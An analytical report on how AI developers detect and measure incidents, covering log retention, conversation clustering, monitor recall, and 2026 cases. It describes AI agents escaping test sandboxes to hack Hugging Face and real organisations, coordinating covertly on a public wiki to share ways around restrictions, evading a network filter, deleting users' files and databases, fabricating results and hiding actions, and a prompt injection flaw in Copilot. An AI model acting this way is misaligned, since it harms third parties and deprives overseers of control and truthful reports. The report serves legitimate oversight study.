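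Many people rent an open model from a cloud company instead. That company could log the model's use, but the developer still wouldn't see the traffic unless the company shared it. Google turns off prompt logging by default for open models on its cloud platform. When an open model's developer says it knows of no serious misuse, it is mostly relying on news coverage and what researchers have told it.

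### The case for reading less

People couldn't read every conversation on a large AI service. If a service handled a billion conversations a day and each took a minute to read, it would need about two million full-time reviewers. Software can scan that many conversations, but it is harder to decide how much scanning, storage and human follow-up people should accept.

European data-protection law lets companies collect only the personal data they need for a given purpose and keep it only as long as necessary. It allows monitoring for safety. Google, for example, relies partly on a provision for "legitimate interests" when it processes Gemini chats to detect abuse and protect the public. Contracts are often stricter. Banks, hospitals and law firms told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material or reports on drug safety, and that any reviewer had to be one of their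 own people.

Users tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and a stored conversation can leak, or a court can order the company to hand it over. Monitoring can also make the service less safe. Google advises people not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. A man who followed that advice might not mention his lithium prescription, and the chatbot then couldn't warn him about taking ibuprofen with it.

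Limited review is partly a choice, and often a defensible one. But a company that chooses not to look at most conversations, even for good reasons, can't fairly cite the lack of observed problems in them as evidence of safety. Developers have tried to avoid this trade-off with tools that let staff learn about conversations without reading them.

### Summarise, cluster, suppress

Anthropic described the first widely known tool of this kind, Clio, in 2024. Clio helps Anthropic see what people discussed in a large set of conversations, such as a million. A Claude model first writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then groups the summaries using k-means clustering, a standard method. Claude reads the summaries in each group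 and gives the group a title, such as "advice on treating back pain".

Clio then discards any group with too few conversations or too few users, and another automated check looks for private details that earlier steps missed. Staff inspect mostly the titles, descriptions and sizes of the remaining groups. Anthropic says that employees using Clio this way have no access to raw conversations through it, and that the results describe only broad patterns.

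Clio can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for, but its discarding step removes the rare harmful events that matter most here. Suppose that in 40 of the million conversations the chatbot recommended ibuprofen to someone on lithium, and that the minimum group size is 1,000 (both figures are invented). If the software puts those 40 into a separate group, the system discards it. If it puts them in with 9,000 other conversations about back pain, the system keeps the group, but its title doesn't mention lithium. Better engineering couldn't simply remove this problem, because a very small group with a precise description may identify a person, and the rule has to hide small groups to protect anyone.

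A larger sample helps because the minimum is a fixed number, not a share of the total. A sample of 100 million conversations would contain about 4,000 such cases, enough to meet the minimum if the summaries mention the interaction and the software sorts finely enough to separate them. Anthropic could also start with a narrower question, such as whether an answer overlooked a medicine the user had mentioned, but someone would have to think of that question first. A sample also can't include conversations that the company never stored.

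### Using models to find unknown failures

Clio sorts conversations by topic. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method at OpenAI that searches for conversations in which the model did something wrong, without specifying in advance what that might be. A reasoning model checks past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user grew more upset or frustrated, then assesses whether ChatGPT's behaviour was to blame. OpenAI then clusters these findings, as in Clio, to identify common themes. It uses only conversations from people whose settings let it improve its models with their data.

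In one conversation, a user made an ambiguously worded request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows and didn't offer a backup. The user ran it and reported losing all their data. Sheahan notes that the mistake would have been difficult to detect without that report. In another conversation, ChatGPT helped polish a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge detected this only because the user's messages sounded distressed, which Sheahan considers fortunate.

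Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. Mood is therefore a useful clue, but a search that relied on it would miss most violations unless worsening moods were very common. If moods worsened in 10% of conversations, for example, those conversations would contain only about 18% of all violations. The search would miss the man who thanks the chatbot for its advice on ibuprofen, and it might miss a user who is delighted to hear that his delusions are true.

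Sheahan also found that newer models make better judges. GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than o1. Since o1 was only about a year old at the time, Sheahan concludes that even quite recent models weren't capable enough for this kind of audit. A newer judge might therefore find problems in an old log that an earlier judge passed as clean, and developers could learn a lot by searching old logs again. They can do this only with logs they still have, and they no longer have most API traffic after a month or two.

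### Counting people in distress

Developers can also choose a rare category in advance and estimate how often it occurs. OpenAI did this for three kinds of distress and published the results in October 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It worked with mental-health clinicians to define what each kind looks like in a conversation, then estimated how many weekly users show signs of it. The numbers in the last column are based on the company's figure for that month of about 800 million weekly users.

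| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Implied number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The three groups may overlap, so adding the numbers could count some people twice. The numbers also aren't counts of incidents. Some people among any 800 million will be psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and OpenAI didn't estimate how many of them ChatGPT had made worse or helped.

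OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, that small differences in method can change the results considerably, and that its estimates might change materially. For example, if a classifier wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000, it would add about 400,000 people to the count, equal to most of the figure for psychosis or mania. If it missed half the real cases, the true number would be twice the number it found. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so even expert judgments would have been an imperfect standard for checking the classifier.

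Still, the figures would describe thousands of people a week unless they were too high by a factor of a hundred or more. Nobody outside the company could have counted these people from press reports or complaints. The conversations had been taking place all along, and the public learned how many there were only because OpenAI decided to measure them and publish the results.

### How much the monitors miss

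Developers publish little about how well their monitors work, and most of what they publish concerns how often a monitor acts. For instance, Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's statement that safeguards divert Fable 5's work to a less capable model in under 5% of sessions. Customers can use that figure to estimate how often the safeguards will interrupt them, but they can't calculate recall from it, because the safeguards might be diverting nearly all the dangerous sessions or only a few.

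Sheahan reports F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct). The test set contained a higher proportion of bad behaviour than real traffic does. That is sensible for comparing judges, but it makes precision look better than it would be in use. If a judge catches 80% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, 94% of its flags are correct on a test set that is half bad, but fewer than 2% are correct in real traffic with one bad conversation in a thousand.

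People who check flags like these will see mostly false alarms and may start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in training, though not in customer traffic. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. If a monitor flagged 80% of real cases and reviewers dismissed a quarter of those flags, the process would catch only 60% of real cases.

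In the same document, Anthropic is also unusually open about how much it monitors. For evaluations, including those by outside testers, it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It discovered three intrusions into real computer systems only when it went back to investigate. It has since extended its monitoring to most of its internal use of AI agents.

There is no comparable account for customer traffic. In 2024, Anthropic did find that its ordinary classifiers sometimes missed rule-breaking content when the user had asked for a translation, and that Clio's groups picked it up. But this doesn't show how many cases both methods missed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't routinely publish their monitors' recall on planted cases in live traffic, the share of conversations that a person reads, or how often reviewers overturn a correct flag. Without those figures,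 outsiders can't justify the minimum detection probability that an upper bound requires.

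## Incidents of 2026 that were found late or by outsiders

From January to September 2026, AI models at several companies broke into other organisations' computer systems or wrote to outside websites without permission. Most of this happened during tests and training runs. The developers had logs of what the models did, and customer privacy did not limit who could read them. The time it took anyone to notice is therefore a rough measure of how well detection works under favourable conditions.

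The table lists the main cases in chronological order. One occurred in May during a test of Google's Gemini model, and Google confirmed it in September.

| Incident | Happened | Found | Found by | Made public | Delay until public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Anthropic, in a follow-up log search | Early September | 7 to 8 months |
| Tests of Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a research model | April onwards | July 24 | Anthropic, in its first log search | July 30 | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
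| Test of Google's Gemini | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | About 4 months |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | May 24 to June 22 | June, then late August | A moderator and apparently OpenAI, then outside researchers | September 4 | 103 days from the first edit |
| OpenAI agents in an Australian Medicare portal | June | Unclear | Apparently OpenAI | September 24 | About 3 months |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | By July 16 | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 | July 16; OpenAI's part on July 21 | 5 days; 10 days for OpenAI's part |
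| OpenAI model evading a network filter in training | September 20 | Within 15 minutes | OpenAI's monitoring system | Late September | Under a week |

These delays are probably shorter than the typical delay, because the table can include only incidents found by early October. Suppose one incident happened each month in 2026, and half were found after one month and half after 18 months. A table made in October would include only incidents found after one month, so its average delay would be one month, while the true average would be nine and a half months.

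### Outsiders who noticed first

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when a group of agents broke out of the test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the attack the most severe incident OpenAI had seen. OpenAI's technical report of August dates it to July 11–13. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until July 20, a week after it had ended.

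OpenAI could have noticed trouble much earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands*, the agents had been leaving each other messages since May through one of OpenAI's own file-sharing services. A Washington Post article listed in the AI Incident Database says that OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice what the models had started doing that spring.

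Several of the other cases might still be unknown if Hugging Face had been less watchful. Anthropic searched its logs because of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI searched its logs from earlier in the year and found further cases, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2026). A chart of known incidents by month would therefore show a steep rise in late summer, but much of that rise would reflect when people began to search.

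The German wiki, DSEwiki, is for software developers and had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents first wrote to it on May 24, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They were working on timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web, and they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. A moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting pages. On June 21 someone on OpenAI's network started browsing the site, and the editing stopped the next day.

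The public heard nothing until September 4, when four researchers published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. Two of them had found the posts in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. The team recovered about 18,000 posts, mostly from DSEwiki's edit history.

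The researchers infer from the visits on June 21 that OpenAI had found the posts and stopped the agents. Reuters also quoted unnamed OpenAI employees who said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and that it confirmed the episode without saying when it had learned of it. OpenAI explained that it had treated the episode as a research matter, not a security incident, and has since promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour. If the researchers are right about June 21, OpenAI detected the incident within a month, and the remaining 75 days were a delay in publication.

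The researchers had unusually good evidence. The site was public and kept its deleted pages, it had been almost inactive for years, and about half of the agents' usernames referred to OpenAI. The same number of posts under ordinary names on a busy forum would have been much harder to find. Outsiders later found smaller traces elsewhere. Fortune (2026) describes about 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites.

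In the Australian case, OpenAI's agents got into a portal for Medicare statistics and read files that weren't public. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the breach public. Altman said that OpenAI had been slower than it would have liked because it had to make sense of "petabytes of agent activity logs" and work with the organisations affected. That is a plausible reason for delay, since even a company with a complete record of an incident can need weeks to work out which of many thousands of agents did what.

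Detection was much faster on September 20, when a model in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shut-off then failed, so the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. The long delays earlier in the year were therefore avoidable, at least for events that a company has set up a live monitor to catch.

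### Anthropic's search of its own logs

Anthropic began searching on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The incidents it found happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve secret information. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open in some environments built by Irregular, an outside contractor.

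By July 24 Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Four of the runs hit the same company. Some of the logs had been stored since April, and finding the incidents took about a day once someone looked. Anthropic acknowledged that live monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner, and that both it and Irregular could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly.

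Anthropic notified the three organisations on July 27. It reached two of them before publishing its findings, and neither had noticed anything. In one incident Claude had also published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of software. PyPI's automated security removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had run it. Anthropic later had to tell PyPI's staff about the incident, so PyPI had presumably treated the package as ordinary malware. As in the lithium case, the responder dealt with the harm correctly without knowing that an AI system had caused it.

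In August, while compiling logs for METR to examine, Anthropic found that its search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. It had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on an AI agent for the search. The missed set contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's systems and read one person's private information.

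In its review of Opus 4.6 earlier in the year, METR had drawn some confidence from weeks of public deployment "without major incidents". That was true, since the January incident involved an early version of the model in a test, but neither METR nor Anthropic knew about it. The January run doesn't look like one of the warning signs Anthropic expected from a model with harmful goals, because the model tried eight times to abandon the task and a fault in the test software prevented it. It was still a serious event, and it went unnoticed in Anthropic's own records for about seven months.

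Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and "no other cases of similar or worse severity". Anthropic didn't say how many milder cases it found.

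Understanding the incidents took longer than finding them. In July Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. It added that the newest of the three models had stopped when it recognised a real target. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models had been reckless and reasoned in a biased way, and that it should not have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs. When it reran the newest model from the point where it had stopped, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The good behaviour reported in July was largely luck, although Anthropic notes that the model might still have stopped later.

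### What a spot check would have found

Developers often review a sample of their logs instead of all of them, as Anthropic generally had for its evaluations. Break-ins occurred in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six. A reviewer who missed all six would have accurately reported that the 1,000 runs contained no break-ins. A 95% chance of including one would have required a sample of about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total.

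Those figures depend on the reviewer recognising a break-in on sight. Each of these runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and some contained more than a thousand actions, nearly all of them legitimate parts of a hacking exercise. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about its first 1,800 actions on the intended target, so a reviewer who read only the beginning would have missed the attack.

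A reviewer who knew where to look could do far better, because all four incidents came from tests that one contractor had built. If those tests accounted for 5,000 of the 141,006 runs (an invented number), a random check of 1,000 of those 5,000 would have had about a 74% chance of including at least one of the six runs. Nobody had a reason to single out this contractor before July, but an automatic check for any connection leaving a supposedly sealed environment would have worked without knowing which contractor to examine.

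The shared contractor also makes it hard to estimate how common such incidents are. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the incidents were a problem in the supply chain for tests, not four independent failures. That is right about the open connection, though the models differed in what they did with it. If one contractor's mistake exposed all seven runs, the number of similar mistakes better predicts next year's incidents than the number of runs.

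The choice of denominator makes an even larger difference. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006 in its first search and seven among 481 million transcripts in the wide one, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mostly because the wide search included a huge number of transcripts where no model had been told to attack anything. Neither rate measures how often a model attacks a real system when it has been told to attack and has an open connection. That would require counting the runs that met both conditions.

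### Why the two searches don't check each other

Taken at face value, capture-recapture estimates suggest that Anthropic's two searches together missed nothing. The first search found three incidents and the wide one found four, including those three, so the formula gives 3 × 4 / 3, or four incidents in total. Counting runs instead of incidents gives 6 × 7 / 6, or seven.

Four known incidents are too few to support that conclusion. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still catch all four about 5% of the time, so even under ideal assumptions, the wide search might have missed half of the incidents that occurred.

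The searches also fit the formula's assumptions poorly. Anthropic designed the wide search after it had found all four incidents, and it would presumably have revised a search that failed to find them again. Both searches looked for signs of internet access, so neither was suited to finding a model that did damage inside the company's own network. The first search could not have found the January incident because it did not cover those runs, but the formula treats that miss as chance.

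Both searches also relied on AI to read the logs, and an AI reader may miss the same problems as the model it is checking. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, built around Claude Opus 4.8, on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. The monitor caught two, but in the PyPI incident it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it concluded from the model's written reasoning that everything was a simulation. When Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. The reviewer in the wide search was also a Claude model, so it could have the same weakness, though it did find the PyPI incident.

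A more independent check would use different people or different records. The security staff of the organisations that Claude attacked had separate records, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had detected nothing. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents over at least eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred. OpenAI's outside review of the Hugging Face attack was narrower. Nolan reports that it covered roughly the week of the breach and gave three researchers a few days at OpenAI's offices. It left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after that week.

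### Tens of thousands of episodes

The incidents in the table may be a small part of what the companies have on file. Mills (2026) reported in Axios on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. This behavior included escaping from test environments, getting around guardrails and trying to avoid monitors. Some episodes had happened in real-world use, and many were not yet public.

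The number comes from unnamed sources. It includes failed attempts, and some of the episodes occurred in tests where the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused any harm, so under the OECD's definitions they would be near misses or other hazards rather than incidents. Several outlets repeated the number, including Anews in *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), but they took it from Mills, so their reports don't confirm it.

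A large total can also reflect a large number of tests. Mills notes that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. In one set of adversarial tests, where Claude Opus 5.5 couldn't complete the task any other way, it tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, about 1.3 million runs would produce 20,000 attempts. Producing that many in 300,000 runs would require a rate of nearly 7%. Nobody can turn the total into a rate without knowing how many runs the companies examined and how hard the tests pushed the models.

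Still, the report is credible on the narrower point that the companies know of far more episodes than they have published. On September 16, OpenAI described six instances of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to Mother Jones. The report is also compatible with Anthropic's finding of only four severe incidents, since minor events can far outnumber severe ones. The companies haven't published how many of the minor episodes were successful and unprompted.

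### From tests to ordinary use

The companies argue that these cases are weak evidence of how often their products cause harm. An OpenAI spokesperson said the tests in one case had "reduced safeguards, under conditions that do not reflect ordinary use", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Anthropic found that the classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised clients that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern".

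This argument is good for the capture-the-flag incidents, in which the models had been told to attack something, but weaker for the wiki, where the agents were only supposed to look things up. Some evidence also comes from outside tests, such as METR's review, published in May, of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The review documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In some, the agents fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done.

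These cases also suggest that incidents in ordinary use would be harder to find. Anthropic could search runs from January because it had kept them. If the January run had been a business customer's session through the API, Anthropic would normally have deleted the transcript long before August. Under zero data retention, or with an open-weight model on a user's own computer, the developer would never have had a transcript.

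Ordinary use has some advantages for detection. The classifiers that the companies had switched off for these tests run on customer traffic, and a customer may notice when an agent does something odd. Test environments may also have received less attention because everyone believed they were sealed. The delays in the table therefore can't be used to estimate delays for customer traffic, where detection might be better for blatant hacking and much worse for anything classifiers aren't designed to catch.

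In a product with enough users, poor detection could leave many incidents unknown even if the incident rate were lower. Anthropic's first search found about 4 affected runs per 100,000. If safeguards and more ordinary tasks cut that rate a thousandfold, and customers ran a billion agent sessions a year, there would still be about 40 break-ins a year. If one in 20 became known, the public would hear of two.

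## What developers cannot see: outcomes of API and agent use

Conversation logs record what the model wrote but seldom what the user did next, which is when most of the harm happens. In the lithium case, the developer's servers hold the dangerous advice, but the record of the poisoning is at a hospital. Even a monitor that caught every bad answer would count only outputs. To count incidents, someone would have to find out what happened after each bad answer.

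OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains some of the most careful measurements of outputs that any developer has published. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labeled the results with software. It estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. It also predicted that sexual content violations would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, whose real rates it knew, and the median error was a factor of 1.2.

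That is accurate enough to help compare models. But no user received the rewritten replies, so they can't have had consequences. After release, a service that sent a billion replies a day would produce about 86,000 harassing ones at the estimated rate. One might be an insult for a character in a novel, and another might be a message that a man sends to his former wife. Both count equally in the statistics and may look similar in the log.

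### From the developer to the person affected

Outcomes are harder for a developer to see when other companies stand between it and the people affected. Suppose a software company sells letting agents a tool that uses a model, through an API, to summarise applicants' references. The model confuses two tenants with the same surname and writes that an applicant once left a flat owing rent, so the letting agent picks someone else.

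| Party | What they see | What they don't see | Reason to keep quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The references and the summary, if it stores them | Who got the flat | Its reputation, and its contract with the software company |
| Software company | Its customers' requests and complaints | Whether the applicant owed rent | Fear of losing customers |
| Letting agent | The summary and the decision | That the summary is wrong | A possible legal claim |
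| Applicant | A polite refusal | The summary, and that an AI system wrote it | None |

Anyone who compared the summary with the references would find the mistake, but the people who have both have little reason to compare them. The applicant has the most reason to complain but sees only the refusal.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to report serious incidents. Under a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, reports would include the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". In this case, the developer could reconstruct events only until the summary left its servers. Losing one flat would probably not count as a serious incident anyway. The paper adds that companies are unsure what liability they take on by documenting and sharing incidents,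 which discourages them from doing either.

One person may also use several developers' models for a single task, as OpenAI's threat reports describe. A fraudster could ask one service to translate a bank's customer letter, another to write a payment page and a third to produce a friendly voice. Each request looks like ordinary office work. None of the three companies sees the victim or has an obvious reason to contact the other two.

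### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account. Staff reviewed the account, closed it and considered telling the police. OpenAI decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so, which CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) gives as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

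On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She shot her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Canadian police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026).

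OpenAI's software had flagged the account, and a person had read it. For the next seven to eight months, the company's records would presumably have shown a violation that it had found and dealt with. Closing the account should have left OpenAI unable to see what its user did next, but she had a second account, as O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter of February 26. Although OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, it discovered the second account only after the killer's name became public.

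The name let OpenAI match an outcome to an account. But if someone discusses violence with a chatbot and then injures a partner at home, the case may never reach a newspaper, and the developer would have nothing to match.

OpenAI told CityNews that it had set a high threshold for referrals because police arriving unannounced can distress people and because referrals raise privacy concerns. It has since loosened its criteria, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police.

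To set a good threshold for referring users to the police, a developer needs to know what happened to the people on both sides of it. Suppose it closes 1,000 accounts for violent content and refers 50 of the users. It may hear back about some of the 50, but it will hear about any of the other 950 only if they do something that makes the news, so it can't tell from its own records whether it should have referred 50 or 500.

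Other companies also held relevant information. CityNews describes a Roblox account linked to a virtual shooting spree, and posts on a website devoted to gore. Only someone with access to all of these records could have seen the pattern, and a system that gave anyone such access would alarm many people who have done nothing wrong.

Outsiders still can't judge what ChatGPT's replies contributed, if anything, to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked for the conversations in February and ordered OpenAI to produce them in September. OpenAI went to court to challenge the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). In November it asked a judge to dismiss lawsuits over the shooting and keep the chat records sealed (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026).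 Deciding whether this was an AI incident requires knowing both the outputs and the outcome, but the public hasn't seen the outputs, and developers usually don't learn the outcome in such cases.

### Deleted files and databases

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026. The next day the investor Matt Shumer reported that an agent had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home folder, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. He was using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for a clean-up task. Three days later the developer Bruno Lemos reported that the model had damaged a production database. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes his screenshot of a message from the agent stating that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Another developer, Joey Kudish, lost files in a clean-up he hadn't requested and recovered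 using backups.

Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex at OpenAI, as saying that the company had investigated "a handful of reports". In the most common case, the user had given Codex full access to the computer without a sandbox to limit what it could touch. The agent tried to set up a temporary folder by changing $HOME, a setting that tells programs where the user's files are, but then deleted $HOME by mistake. The same command to delete $HOME could appear in a log whether the setting pointed to a temporary folder, making the deletion harmless, or still pointed to the user's real folder, making it disastrous.

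The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* treated the handful of reports as a count of cases, saying that deletions occurred "in a handful" of them, and added that OpenAI considered them extremely rare. They may well be, but we can't tell from the number of reports without knowing roughly what share of affected users reported a deletion.

Some losses probably go unreported. Shumer's post had 4.5 million views, but most people who lose their files have no such audience. Someone with a backup may restore it without reporting the loss. Others may blame themselves for switching on full access, or not notice for a year that a folder of old photographs is gone. On OpenAI's forum, a user in the thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* described losing 700 GB to Codex with an earlier model, months before GPT-5.6. Nobody appears to have verified that account,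 but it suggests that the problem may have begun before July.

OpenAI had some warning from its own tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5, on a test of whether a model leaves a user's changes alone. Simulations of OpenAI's internal coding work also predicted more actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In the system card, published on release day, OpenAI advised users to supervise the agent's work. But OpenAI couldn't use tests on planted files to identify the users whose real files would be lost.

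User complaints can reveal outcomes that a developer's logs don't show. Ezell and colleagues note that people who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the matching log. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes how engineers investigating earlier complaints improved the feedback command in Codex and found it valuable. This method depends on users noticing the damage and knowing which program caused it.

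### People who never used the system

Shumer knew at once that an AI agent had deleted his files, but people whose records are in a company's database may not know when an agent deletes them. In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted the production database of a business called SaaStr. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to SOFX's *AI coding agent wipes startup’s entire database in nine seconds*.

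Those executives hadn't used the assistant, and presumably didn't know that one was working on data about them until the story came out. SaaStr noticed the problem because the database was empty. If the assistant had instead put the wrong details in twelve of the records, SaaStr might not have noticed either. An executive might have missed an invitation or a payment and blamed a clerical error. The companies further up the supply chain would have had a log of twelve edits that looked routine.

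Sexualised deepfakes can also harm people who never used the system. Canada's privacy commissioner investigated X Corp. and xAI after widespread reports that the chatbot Grok had produced large volumes of such deepfakes. According to Mondaq's *Who Is Responsible When AI Is Misused?*, the commissioner found in June 2026 that the companies had broken privacy law. The commissioner rejected their argument that users were responsible because they wrote the prompts.

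A person in such an image may never learn that it exists, or may not know which program made it. But counting outputs works much better here than it does for the letting agent's tool, because the violation lies largely in the image itself. A company that examines the images can count much of the harm without hearing from anyone, though it still wouldn't learn who lost a job or paid a blackmailer.

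### What an investigator needs

Once someone reports an incident, an investigator has to work out why it happened. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes into three groups: the system's design and training, its circumstances, and errors in how it handled the task. To tell these apart, they say, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. For an agent that deleted a client's database, the information needed is roughly as follows.

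| Information | What it could reveal | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, model's reasoning and actions | Whether the agent misread the request or obeyed an instruction that an attacker had planted | The developer or application company, while either keeps logs |
| Logs from the software around the model | Whether an error message failed to reach the model | Whoever runs that software |
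| Model version, training details and record of changes | Whether an update altered the agent's behaviour | The developer |
| The tool's permissions and settings | Why the agent was able to delete anything | The application company or the user |
| The state of the database before and after | What was lost | The client or its hosting company, if either kept a copy |

No party has all the records, and some may not exist anywhere. If the developer and the application company both discard the conversation under their retention rules, nobody can recover the model's reasoning. A log of an agent's web browsing may not show what the user or agent agreed to in an earlier session. Even when the reasoning is recorded in full, the reasons a model writes down aren't always the ones behind its actions.

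Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period, and for longer where agents handle money or other sensitive tasks. They accept that privacy concerns and storage costs limit this, and that zero data retention may prevent a full investigation. Their framework starts from a reported incident, so it would help explain the database deletion, but it isn't designed to find deletions that nobody reported or to trace what happened to the people in the records.

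EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much can stay hidden even after a problem becomes public. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Public advisories described what could happen but left out the logs and design details that would show why Copilot obeyed, so outsiders can't judge how much risk remained after the fix. A victim would have had little to notice, because the data would still have been in its usual place.

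### Whether agents leave better records

Defenders of agents can reply that agents are easier to check than chatbots, because an agent's log records the action itself, while a chatbot's log records advice that someone may or may not follow. This argument is good when the action itself is the harm. In Shumer's case, the command explicitly named his home folder. OpenAI could in principle search its stored logs for similar commands and find users who lost files but never complained.

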